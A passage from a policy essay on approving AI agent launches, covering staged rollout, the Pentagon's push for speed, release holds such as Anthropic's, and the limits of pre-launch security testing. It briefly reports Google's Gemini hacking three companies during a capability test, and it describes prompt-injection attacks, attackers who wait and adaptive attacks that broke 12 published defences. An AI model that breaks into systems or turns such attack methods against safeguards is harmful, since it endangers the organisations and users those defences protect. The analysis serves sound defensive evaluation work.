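After launch, Waymo's staff compare the cars' performance with the predictions behind the approval, and can suspend all or part of the service. The comparison lets them test the earlier approval, which is usually not possible when approval consists only of signing a set of documents.

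The process has weaknesses as a model for others. The people who assess, approve and independently review a release all work for Waymo, which earns money when the fleet grows. Outsiders can't check every target, because the paper gives the threshold for one criterion as "X%". California provides some outside control. Its motor vehicle department approved an amended operating area in a letter of 21 November 2025, which Waymo attached to a filing with the state's utilities regulator.

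### Attackers who wait

Waymo's safe miles are evidence about later miles because pedestrians behave much the same in the tenth week of a rollout as in the first. The retailer can't assume this of attackers. One who finds a flaw during the canary has a reason to keep quiet until the agent can reach every customer, and ordinary traffic won't expose the flaw in the meantime. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Honest customers don't write such emails, so thousands of tickets handled without incident would not show whether one would work.

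The Instagram takeovers fit this objection. They began in mid-April, so a four-week trial starting in early March, the month of Meta's rollout, would have ended before the first one. The attackers may simply have found the flaw late, but the trial would still have misled Meta.

Supporters of staged release reply that the stages still limit the loss. An attacker who strikes early reaches less, and one who waits risks somebody else using the flaw first or the retailer fixing it. Meta took more than six weeks to notice the takeovers, which may have affected up to about 20,000 people. If the assistant had been able to reset only one account in twenty, the figure might have been nearer 1,000, assuming attackers did not single out the accounts it could reach.

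The reply holds only if the retailer limits which records the agent can open. If it sends one email in ten to the agent at random, an attacker who writes ten times has a 65% chance of reaching it, and the agent may be able to open any customer's record. The retailer should instead choose existing customers for the trial and let the agent open only their records. If the loss grows with the number of records, a leak at the 10% stage would then cost about $400,000, which a retailer with $2 million in the bank can survive.

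This cap disappears at full release, and a patient attacker will wait until then. From that point the retailer must rely on the permanent limits in the design. Bengio and colleagues also note that defences which withstood earlier attacks can fail against new ones, and they want attack tests to continue as an agent's abilities grow. The retailer should therefore run a new round of tests before each rise in the refund limit, because a $500 refund will attract people who would not have bothered with $20.

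## The view that delay is the larger risk

The retailer's six stages would take about half a year, and for most of that time most customers would wait as long for a reply as they did before. People who think delay is the larger risk want an organisation to count that waiting as a harm, just as it counts a leak. They add that the old way of working also has risks, which nobody had to sign off on this year because it was already in use.

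### The military's case for speed

The bluntest official statement of this view comes from the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders and officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, but Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk.

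He argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "speed wins". A retailer that launches a tool six months late loses six months of savings, but an army that does so may meet an opponent who already has one, which puts its soldiers in more danger. The same soldiers also suffer much of the harm if the tool fails, which makes the tradeoff fairer than the retailer's. But a targeting system's mistakes may harm civilians, who have no say in how fast the army moves.

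Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. There is a decent security argument for such a deadline. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, more than a third of the attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5. An organisation that takes a year to approve an upgrade may spend that year running the more vulnerable model.

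But thirty days would cover the retailer's two weeks of shadow mode and not its canary, so everyone would have the new model before there was much evidence of how people behave with it.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The memorandum lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including authorisations to operate, testing and certification. Hegseth gave this job to a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute and refer other problems to higher officials for immediate resolution. In a speech three days later, Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

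The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it cannot waive the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires agencies to run a security programme based on NIST's standards. But the department's own rules determine much of what an approval involves, such as the forms, the tests and the number of controls an official insists on, and the board can probably waive most of these rules. Hegseth did not state what the board must consider before waiving a requirement, or whether it must publish its decision.

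There is little public sign of what the board has done since. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, mentioned neither the board nor approval times in his May statement to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He did report that his office now awards some contracts in as little as 45 days, a process that used to take years. At the subcommittee's hearing, Owen West, who directs the unit that brings commercial technology into the military, still listed authority to operate and testing among the barriers that delay delivery (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*, transcript).

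The department's later rules are also more cautious than the January memorandum. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction on software took effect on 8 September. The instruction urges staff to write software with AI, but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Before deploying AI-enabled systems, the department's branches must check that they have done enough to reduce the risks.

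### Why approvals take so long

The most detailed account of the delays is Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Major Katherine Carroll, a former Space Force fellow there, follows an imaginary programme manager who wants to field a commercial drone swarm with the Air Force, the Army and the Navy. The manager meets these obstacles in turn:

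1. *Finding someone who can sign.* No directory of authorising officials exists, and the Air Force's department alone has had more than two dozen. A drone swarm that defends a base might belong to the official for aircraft or the one for security forces. At least one real programme met a backlog of more than a year.
2. *Learning what that official wants.* The requirements often sit on internal portals that need special credentials. Some offices even restrict access to blank forms.
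3. *Meeting the controls.* NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, of which several hundred usually apply. Some officials accept a critical few to begin with, and others want everything at once.
4. *Passing the assessment.* The assessor may not know the technology. Some have demanded documents about physical hardware for systems that run in a cloud.
5. *Waiting for the signature.* One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems, and may send a package back because a document is missing.
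6. *Starting again.* When the Army wants the system that the Air Force has approved, its official may reject the first assessment and ask for a new package.

Carroll traces much of this to incentives. An authorising official is held responsible for a breach but not for a delay, so asking for one more document is always safer for the official. Programme managers respond by looking for an official who asks for less, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping", so the process can be both slow and lax.

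Carroll reports that a disproportionate share of the time for a first approval goes to the first half of the process, before anyone implements or assesses a control. She bases this on what practitioners told her, not on measurements. If most of the wait comes from looking for the right official and the right form, waiving the tests would save little time and give up evidence.

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage, so nobody can check how long approval takes. Programme managers count from the day of the contract, while officials count from the day they receive a complete package. The nearest thing to a measurement is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took as long as 36 months.

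Without a baseline, the department can't show that its approval process does more harm than it prevents, or show later that the board sped up approvals. Congress may have started to fix this. Section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires deadlines for approvals, written reasons for delays, and a twice-yearly report to Congress on approvals and refusals.

The most serious evidence in the study is one person's testimony. A former intelligence officer said on a podcast that he "firmly believed" civilians had died because of software, while fixes for known faults were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval. Carroll writes that civilians "may" have died, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The example concerns repairs to a system already in use, not the launch of a new one.

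### A quicker approval that keeps the assessment

Carroll's remedies would mostly cut waiting time while keeping the checks. Agencies would publish which officials can approve what and which critical controls each system must meet, so that a company could build to those controls before bidding. They would also submit evidence in a standard machine-readable format, which a second official's software could read without anyone retyping it.

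Once a system had met the critical controls and been approved, AI agents would attack it continuously while it ran, and the team would fix the most serious weaknesses they found. Carroll argues that this would replace a checklist that assessors often fill in without understanding the system. She also warns that people may trust the AI's findings too readily, and that a shared store of every system's weaknesses would be valuable to spies.

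Under the boldest proposal, once any military or intelligence official approved a system, every service could field it immediately unless it appeared on a "no list" of exceptions such as nuclear command systems, next-generation fighter aircraft and nuclear submarines. Officials who wanted a system on the list would have to argue for adding it.

This presumption is hard to reconcile with Carroll's own point that a technology may be acceptable in one setting and insecure in another. Suppose the Air Force approves a swarm that watches a fence, and the Army then connects it to a network that carries intelligence reports. The presumption would let the Army go ahead, with the AI attackers as the only safeguard against a mistake. They would need to test the Army's set-up before it carried real data, which amounts to a short assessment.

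Carroll does not go as far as the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the department to drop compliance checks before authorisation and make vendors pay if something went wrong. She argues that a penalty cannot repair the damage when a system that nobody assessed exposes sensitive data.

### The legal objection and the reply

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a law article about the strategy, mainly objects that the strategy turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". Under the board, the official who wants a test may have to explain why it should be kept, whereas a baseline requires the team to explain why its system is safe enough. The article also criticises a clause allowing "any lawful use" of a model, which the department will put in its AI contracts. A supplier's own limits on use would no longer protect anyone, so the government would have to manage those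 risks itself, with an acquisition workforce thinned by retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls, the substitute protections that apply when someone waives the original ones. She called 30 days an "extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

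Hegseth's speech comes closest to a reply. He defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" capabilities used "securely and within the laws" that govern the department. His supporters can add that the board has no power over statutes, and that Congress too has lost patience with slow approvals. They can also point to requirements that do nothing for security, such as hardware documents for a cloud system. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the department to keep demanding strict cybersecurity from them while it shortens testing and authorisation.

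That reply shows that the board's waivers can be legal and sometimes sensible. It doesn't answer Tillipman's objection, because a waiver can also remove a useful requirement without replacing it. The board could address this with little effort by recording, for each waiver, which risk the requirement addressed, what now addresses it and when the waiver ends. OMB already asks for something similar when civilian agencies waive its rules for high-impact AI.

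Requiring officials to document a waiver doesn't limit what they may waive. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, including bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that experts were still alarmed.

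### What software teams' experience adds

The best-known evidence that outside approval slows work without making it safer comes from ordinary software. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that is now part of Google, has surveyed software teams for over a decade. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that teams that needed an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely as other teams to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a smaller share of changes that cause a fault and need repair.

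According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which makes faults harder to find. It recommends that a colleague review each change and that automated tests catch the faults the reviewer misses.

These are survey answers about conventional software, and some teams may have adopted stricter approval because their failures were more serious. The answers also cover only failures that somebody noticed, whereas a support agent may leak addresses for weeks while appearing to work normally. DORA studied changes to software that was already running. Its results are a good argument against sending every small update to a committee, but a weak one against checking a new agent before it first opens customers' records.

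DORA's 2025 report on software development with AI offers less support to advocates of speed. In its survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were also less stable.

### What the delayed systems would have delivered

A delay loses only the benefits the system would have brought, and measurements of those benefits vary widely. In the British government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day in late 2024. At that rate, a three-month delay would lose an office of 1,000 people about 26,000 hours. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot of Copilot, it found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, which suggests the same delay might lose almost no output.

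Hospitals have better evidence because some have run randomised trials. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 American doctors to one of two AI tools that draft notes from a consultation, or to neither. One tool cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with having neither. The other made no significant difference, so a hospital would have had no clear benefit from rushing to buy it.

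The strongest case for deploying quickly comes from Kenya. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that checks clinicians' decisions at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda. At that rate, each month of delay would mean diagnostic errors in about 1,800 visits that the tool could have prevented. However, patients whose clinicians had the tool did not report significantly better recovery, and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

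The military's own figures are harder to interpret. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Congress that an Army corps had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, to write an operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. Such an order usually takes six to nine months. Michael did not compare the quality of the orders, so a reader can't tell whether commanders got an equally good plan.

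Stanley credited Maven, an AI targeting and command system, with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran and with cutting some targeting steps from days to seconds. He gave no error rates. He also called Maven the "hard-earned result of a seven-year journey", in which engineers worked alongside the troops who used it. If he is right, those years of practice probably improved the system more than a quick approval could have.

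### What a month's delay costs

The retailer can estimate the cost of its own delay as the net benefit it forgoes, compared with whatever it uses in the meantime. The sponsor will probably quote the original agent's savings of $50,000 a month instead.

| What the retailer delays | What customers have meanwhile | Average cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| The redesigned agent | Staff only | $33,200 |
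| The redesigned agent | The plain web refund form | About $14,900 |
| The original agent | The plain web refund form | Nothing: waiting gains about $11,300 |
| A fix for a hole in the original agent, which stays on | The agent with the hole | About $76,700 |

Delay does little harm when something adequate already does the job, and waiting is better than launching when the new system is worse than the existing option. Delay also does almost no harm when the benefit is a guess, as it was for the second note-taking tool.

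The last row shows why the argument against delay is strongest for repairs. A leak is far more likely while the hole stays open, so each month the repair spends in a queue costs more than the agent saves. The retailer could limit its loss to about $30,000 a month by switching the agent off, but soldiers who depend on a faulty system in the field may not have that choice. Delay can also add risk when there is no known hole. An Amazon Web Services employee, quoted by Carroll, complained that lengthy approvals hinder the company from bringing its more secure designs to the government's secret networks. He was speaking for a vendor, but a long queue does keep old protections in use.

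Delay also creates a risk if staff won't wait. They may turn to shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without approval, and a support worker could paste a customer's complaint, address included, into a public chatbot. The Pentagon's September instruction forbids staff to put non-public code into unapproved AI services, which suggests that officials worry about shadow AI, but the ban isn't evidence of how often it happens. The retailer could address this without rushing the agent by giving staff, within weeks, an approved drafting assistant that can't access customer records or send anything.

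A retailer persuaded by these arguments might write two rules for approving changes. A change that only fixes a security flaw or removes one of the agent's powers goes live the same day, once a colleague has reviewed it and it has passed the automated tests, and the risk owner checks it afterwards. A change that gives the agent a new power waits for the evidence, and a sponsor who wants it sooner has to show the net cost of each month's delay.

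## The view that some systems should not go live yet

Under the retailer's rules, a change that gives the agent a new power can't go live until there is evidence about its risk. The rules assume that this evidence will come and that the retailer could accept the risk it reveals. People who hold the cautious view think that, for some systems, one of these assumptions is false. They would not let such a system go live, or would require a specific change first, even if the system would save money in most years.

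The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies share this doubt about evidence. They wrote in May 2026 that many tests of agent security are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture live conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The retailer's limit, a 5% yearly chance of losing more than $1 million, is of little use if nobody can show whether an agent stays within it.

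### Deciding without a probability

A reviewer who can't estimate the chance of an attack can still ask what would happen if one worked. David C answers this by imagining an attacker who has direct access to the agent's tools. He doubts that a language model belongs in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The retailer's original agent fails this test. It could open any customer's record and send email, so an attacker could take the whole customer list, a $4 million loss for a retailer with $2 million in the bank. The redesigned agent does much better. If its refund program pays out at most $500 a day, an attacker who controlled the model for a week would get at most $3,500. Neither figure depends on how likely an attack is, though the second holds only if the code enforces the limits.

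The test's weakness is that it ignores benefits. The Kenyan tool that checks clinicians' decisions could, at worst, lead a clinician to give a fatal treatment, yet clinicians who had it made fewer treatment errors. The test suits attacks better than honest mistakes, because an attacker looks for the worst outcome and repeats it.

### How far the official advice goes

None of the official bodies says that AI in general should stay switched off. The firmest refusal, from CISA and its partners, is also the narrowest. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial control, where safety means protecting people and property from physical harm, for instance at a dam or a wastewater plant.

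The same guidance allows other kinds of AI close to the machinery. Some controllers already run small predictive models that help keep equipment in a known safe state. Operators typically use language models higher up, in the business network, perhaps on data exported from the control system. Randomness in a language model's answers does little harm in a draft, so a water company might let one draft the maintenance plan for a failing pump that a predictive model has spotted, but not let it decide whether to shut the pump down.

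The six agencies rule out more, advising organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that organisations consider whether to drop a low-value process altogether. For example, if staff spend hours on a report that nobody reads, their department could stop producing it instead of having an agent write it.

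### A ban, a narrower use and a hold

These answers are easy to blur. The benefits office might choose any of them when it decides whether its agent may change claimants' bank details:

| Answer | What the office decides | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No language model may change bank details | Somebody persuades the office to reopen the question |
| Narrower use | The agent answers questions and looks up payment dates | The office approves a further task |
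| Conditional hold | The agent may not change bank details until staff phone every claimant first and outside testers have failed to get round the call | The office shows that it has met the condition |

A hold has an advantage over a ban because the team knows what to work on, but it can waste their time if they can't meet the condition. For example, David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever solve prompt injection, so holding a design until someone does may amount to banning it. The office would do better to ban that design openly and invite the team to propose another.

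### The European Parliament's tablets

In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and their staff, according to InfoCom's *Περιορισμοί στη χρήση εργαλείων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης από ευρωβουλευτές* (2026). The Parliament's IT department had concluded that it couldn't guarantee the security of the data. Some features sent data to outside cloud services for tasks that the device could have done itself. The features would stay off until the department had worked out how much data reached the suppliers.

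Members lost writing and summarising tools, enhanced virtual assistants and web page summaries. They kept email, calendars and documents, so the loss was probably small. The condition for ending the hold was factual, and engineers can investigate it by recording what the devices send. But outsiders couldn't follow the answer because the Parliament declined to say which features it had disabled or on which operating systems.

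### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has delayed releases of its own products. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in October 2026 that the company had trained a model of its top class, Mythos, by February and kept it from the public for about four months. During those months, a few partners used it to strengthen their cyber defences. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) presents the disclosure as part of Amodei's defence of the company's record.

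On 30 November he announced more restrictions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describe them.

| What Anthropic holds back | What it gives up | What ends the hold |
|---|---|---|
| General release of a Mythos-level model (February to June) | Part of its lead over rivals | Safeguards against misuse for hacking, ready in June |
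| General release of new frontier models | Sales of those models for now | Better filters against misuse |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | Two weeks of the new model's help | 14 days pass |
| The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety |

The two-week wait and the training delay apply inside the company, before any customer is involved. Delaying only the release would not prevent break-ins during testing, like those Anthropic disclosed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists another case, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its abilities.

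How much the delay hurts Anthropic is hard to judge from outside. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks would be 12% to 23% of that lead. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay was harmless.

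Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and Amodei believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong.

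### Conditions that somebody can check

That objection applies to most holds. "Until the filters improve" sets no standard, because letting through 39 harmful requests in 1,000 instead of 40 would count as an improvement. The six agencies advise putting containment ahead of efficiency "until" security practices, tests and standards "mature", but they don't say how to recognise maturity. When OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, it said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. That explains the halt but doesn't specify what result would end it.

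A checkable version of the filter condition might require the filter to let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests from outside testers and block fewer than 1 in 200 harmless ones. Both limits are needed because a filter that blocked everything would meet the first. The testers should choose the requests and keep them private so that the company can't tune the filter to the test. A review date would keep the hold from becoming a ban that nobody had decided on.

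Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety, security and alignment research, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. That makes the wait harder to verify than it looks, even though it needs only two dates. Nobody outside the company saw the original November training date either. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might just have finished one round of initial training and moved on to the next stage as usual.

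There is some outside evidence. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access much like an employee's. They could check when a training run began and what a new model did in its first two weeks. However, thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

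A developer that sets its own conditions for release can also change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protections, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy does state which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. That policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. The company's main list of changes didn't mention the difference, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

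A retailer can guard against this with fairly little effort. The risk owner writes the condition before the team starts work on it, and any later change needs the risk owner's signature and a stated reason. The Mythos hold suggests that a developer can keep to a condition it set itself, since Anthropic released the model when the safeguards were ready, although Anthropic also judged whether they were ready.

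### Staff who turn to other tools

The most common objection to a hold is that people get around it. This seems to have happened at the Parliament. Its February email asked members to consider similar precautions on their personal devices, which the IT department didn't control. tportal's *AI halucinacije i izmišljeni zakoni brinu Bruxelles* (2026) reports that by July the Parliament was preparing its own AI platform to make members and their assistants less reliant on public AI tools for speeches, amendments and parliamentary questions. Some of that reliance may predate the switch-off, so it doesn't prove that the hold made things worse.

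The platform is also the best reply to the objection. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the EPGenAI Hub and describes it as "sanctioned access" to models from several companies. *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) lists Llama, GPT-OSS, Mistral Small, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. An institution can run the first three on its own computers, which would address the worry about data leaving the building. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet would need other safeguards. Five months is still a long gap, and an institution planning a ban could have the substitute ready on the day the ban takes effect.

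The objection is strongest for drafting and summarising, which anyone can do with a public chatbot on a phone. It is weaker for the retailer's refund agent, because a public chatbot has no connection to the refund program. A worker could still let an AI agent use their own login, so the retailer should forbid that and watch for refunds that arrive faster than a person could type them.

### Rivals who go ahead

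A developer may also ask what a hold achieves if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model next month. One reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when another company does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

The calculation assumes that stopping has no effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that the chance of a good outcome rises to 90% if rivals slow down too. Stopping is then better if rivals are more than two-thirds likely to follow. At exactly two-thirds, the chance of a good outcome is 80% (two-thirds of 90% plus one-third of 60%), the same as for going ahead. These figures are guesses, but they show that much of the dispute is about whether rivals would follow. Amodei thinks responsible practices spread because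 job candidates and customers ask for them. He also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait.

Some companies might promise to hold back a system unless a less careful rival is about to overtake them. This condition makes the promise easier to give, but it also lets any rival end the hold. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every competitor joined, arguing that one never would.

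A delay can still help when rivals are close behind. Amodei says the four months before the Mythos release gave many companies time to prepare for AI that is good at hacking. The objection hardly applies to the retailer. A model that helps hackers can hurt people anywhere, whoever releases it, but a leak from the retailer's support agent would harm its customers even if a competitor's agent were careless too. The retailer might lose some sales to a shop with faster refunds, and it can count that loss as a cost of delay.

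### Advice that organisations already ignore

The six agencies open their guidance by noting that AI agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, including on mission-critical tasks. They then advise using agents only where the risk is low, but go on to explain how to handle high-stakes actions, which they say should require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. An operator could fairly conclude that the agencies don't expect anyone to keep to low-risk uses.

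Supporters can reply that widespread use isn't evidence of safety, and that instructions for high-stakes actions are useful to organisations that have already gone past the limit. Those replies are reasonable, but the limit would be more convincing if the agencies had said where low risk ends. The closest they come is advising organisations to classify each action by its impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed. By that test, a $30 refund is low-risk but a change to a claimant's bank account isn't.

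An organisation can enforce the limit on itself even if others ignore it. The agencies recommend building agents so that one approved for low-risk tasks cannot move on to riskier ones on its own. At the benefits office, the agent's login would have no permission to change bank details, and only the risk owner could grant that permission. Staff who wanted the agent to do more would have to request each extra permission specifically.

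## Whether tests before launch can measure the security risk

The assessment in an AI agent's authorization package is supposed to show the approving official how much risk remains. The six agencies' May 2026 guidance calls reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible" with present methods. If the agencies are right, the official is accepting a risk that nobody has reliably measured.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still recommend red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. They also suggest varying the agent's tools, its independence and the timing of the test, and using the results to find weak points. But they doubt that a good result proves an agent secure.

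Qi and colleagues are more optimistic. Their survey of agent security gives guidance on which measurements can be used to decide on a release. One is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Basing the decision on this rate works only if the rate in the test is close to the rate after launch.

### How little a clean test rules out

Suppose testers send the retailer's support agent 300 hostile emails, and none gets it to reveal a customer's record. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each email had a 1% chance of working, all 300 would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 failures rule out rates above 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%.

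If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the highest success rate that the test does not rule out at the 5% level is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*. Bhardwaj's interval, used earlier to plan the retailer's offline tests, is a little stricter. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another.

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If it succeeds 1 time in 10,000, that chance falls to about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

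The retailer can calculate how much testing its own figures would require. Suppose the original agent receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, and one successful attack is enough to leak the customer list.

| Yearly chance of a leak the retailer wants to stay below | Highest success rate per email | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the estimate if the code has a hole) | 1 in 3,500 | 10,400 |
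| 11% (the break-even point) | 1 in 8,600 | 25,700 |
| 5% (the retailer's limit) | 1 in 19,500 | 58,400 |
| 2% (the estimate if the code is sound) | 1 in 49,500 | 148,000 |

Finding 148,000 attacks that differ from one another in any useful way would be much harder than paying to run them. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an AI agent to try to extract a secret. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts, so the rule gives a true success rate of at most 1 in 2,000. The attempts cost $500 in model use, or about 8 cents each, so 148,000 would cost about $12,000. But 300 rewordings of one email are closer to a single attempt than to 300 separate ones.

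### Why real attempts are not independent

Real attackers learn from failure. David C expects them to refine an attack before it works, so he advises watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. A patient attacker's hundredth email is therefore more likely to succeed than the first, but the formula treats them as equally likely to succeed.

An attacker can also practise on other companies' systems. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of successful attacks on one model also work on others. Someone could spend a week attacking a different company's agent and send the retailer only the email that worked. If it worked again, the retailer's log would show one attempt and one success. Once an email has worked, the attacker can send it again or sell it.

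The formula can also overstate the risk. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6, tested while operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after only eight. Probably attacks succeeded at once in some test scenarios and failed nearly every time in others. An average over scenarios hides that difference, and the retailer has only one scenario, which might be of either kind.

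### Defences that passed their own tests

The best evidence on attackers who adapt comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and they took 12 published defences against prompt injection or against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fell into four groups:

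- extra instructions that remind the model which text to trust
- training the model on examples of known attacks
- separate filter models that look for hostile text
- hidden checks that depend on something the attacker doesn't know

For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it, and let the attack change in response to its failures. Three of the four kinds were automated, and the fourth came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because software that grades attacks can be fooled.

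Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against attacks adapted to them. Two that add instructions had let through only about 1% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack beat them more than 95% of the time. For a model trained on known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most effective of the four filters still let through 71% of attacks. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an attack designed without knowledge of it, and 95% of the time against one designed with full knowledge. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

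These tests were hard on the defences because the attackers had a great deal of computing power and could see how confident the filters were, which a stranger emailing the retailer could not. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in security research, where people assume the attacker knows the design. They also warn against using the numbers to compare defences, since each faced a different test. None of the 12 defences limits what an agent's tools can do, so we can learn little from the results about a refund cap enforced by ordinary code.

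A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a system is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. In their view, a test can never prove a defence robust, only show that serious attempts to break it failed. An official who reads "0 of 300" in a package should therefore ask who attacked, for how long, what they knew about the system, and whether they changed their approach after failing.

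### The largest recent tests

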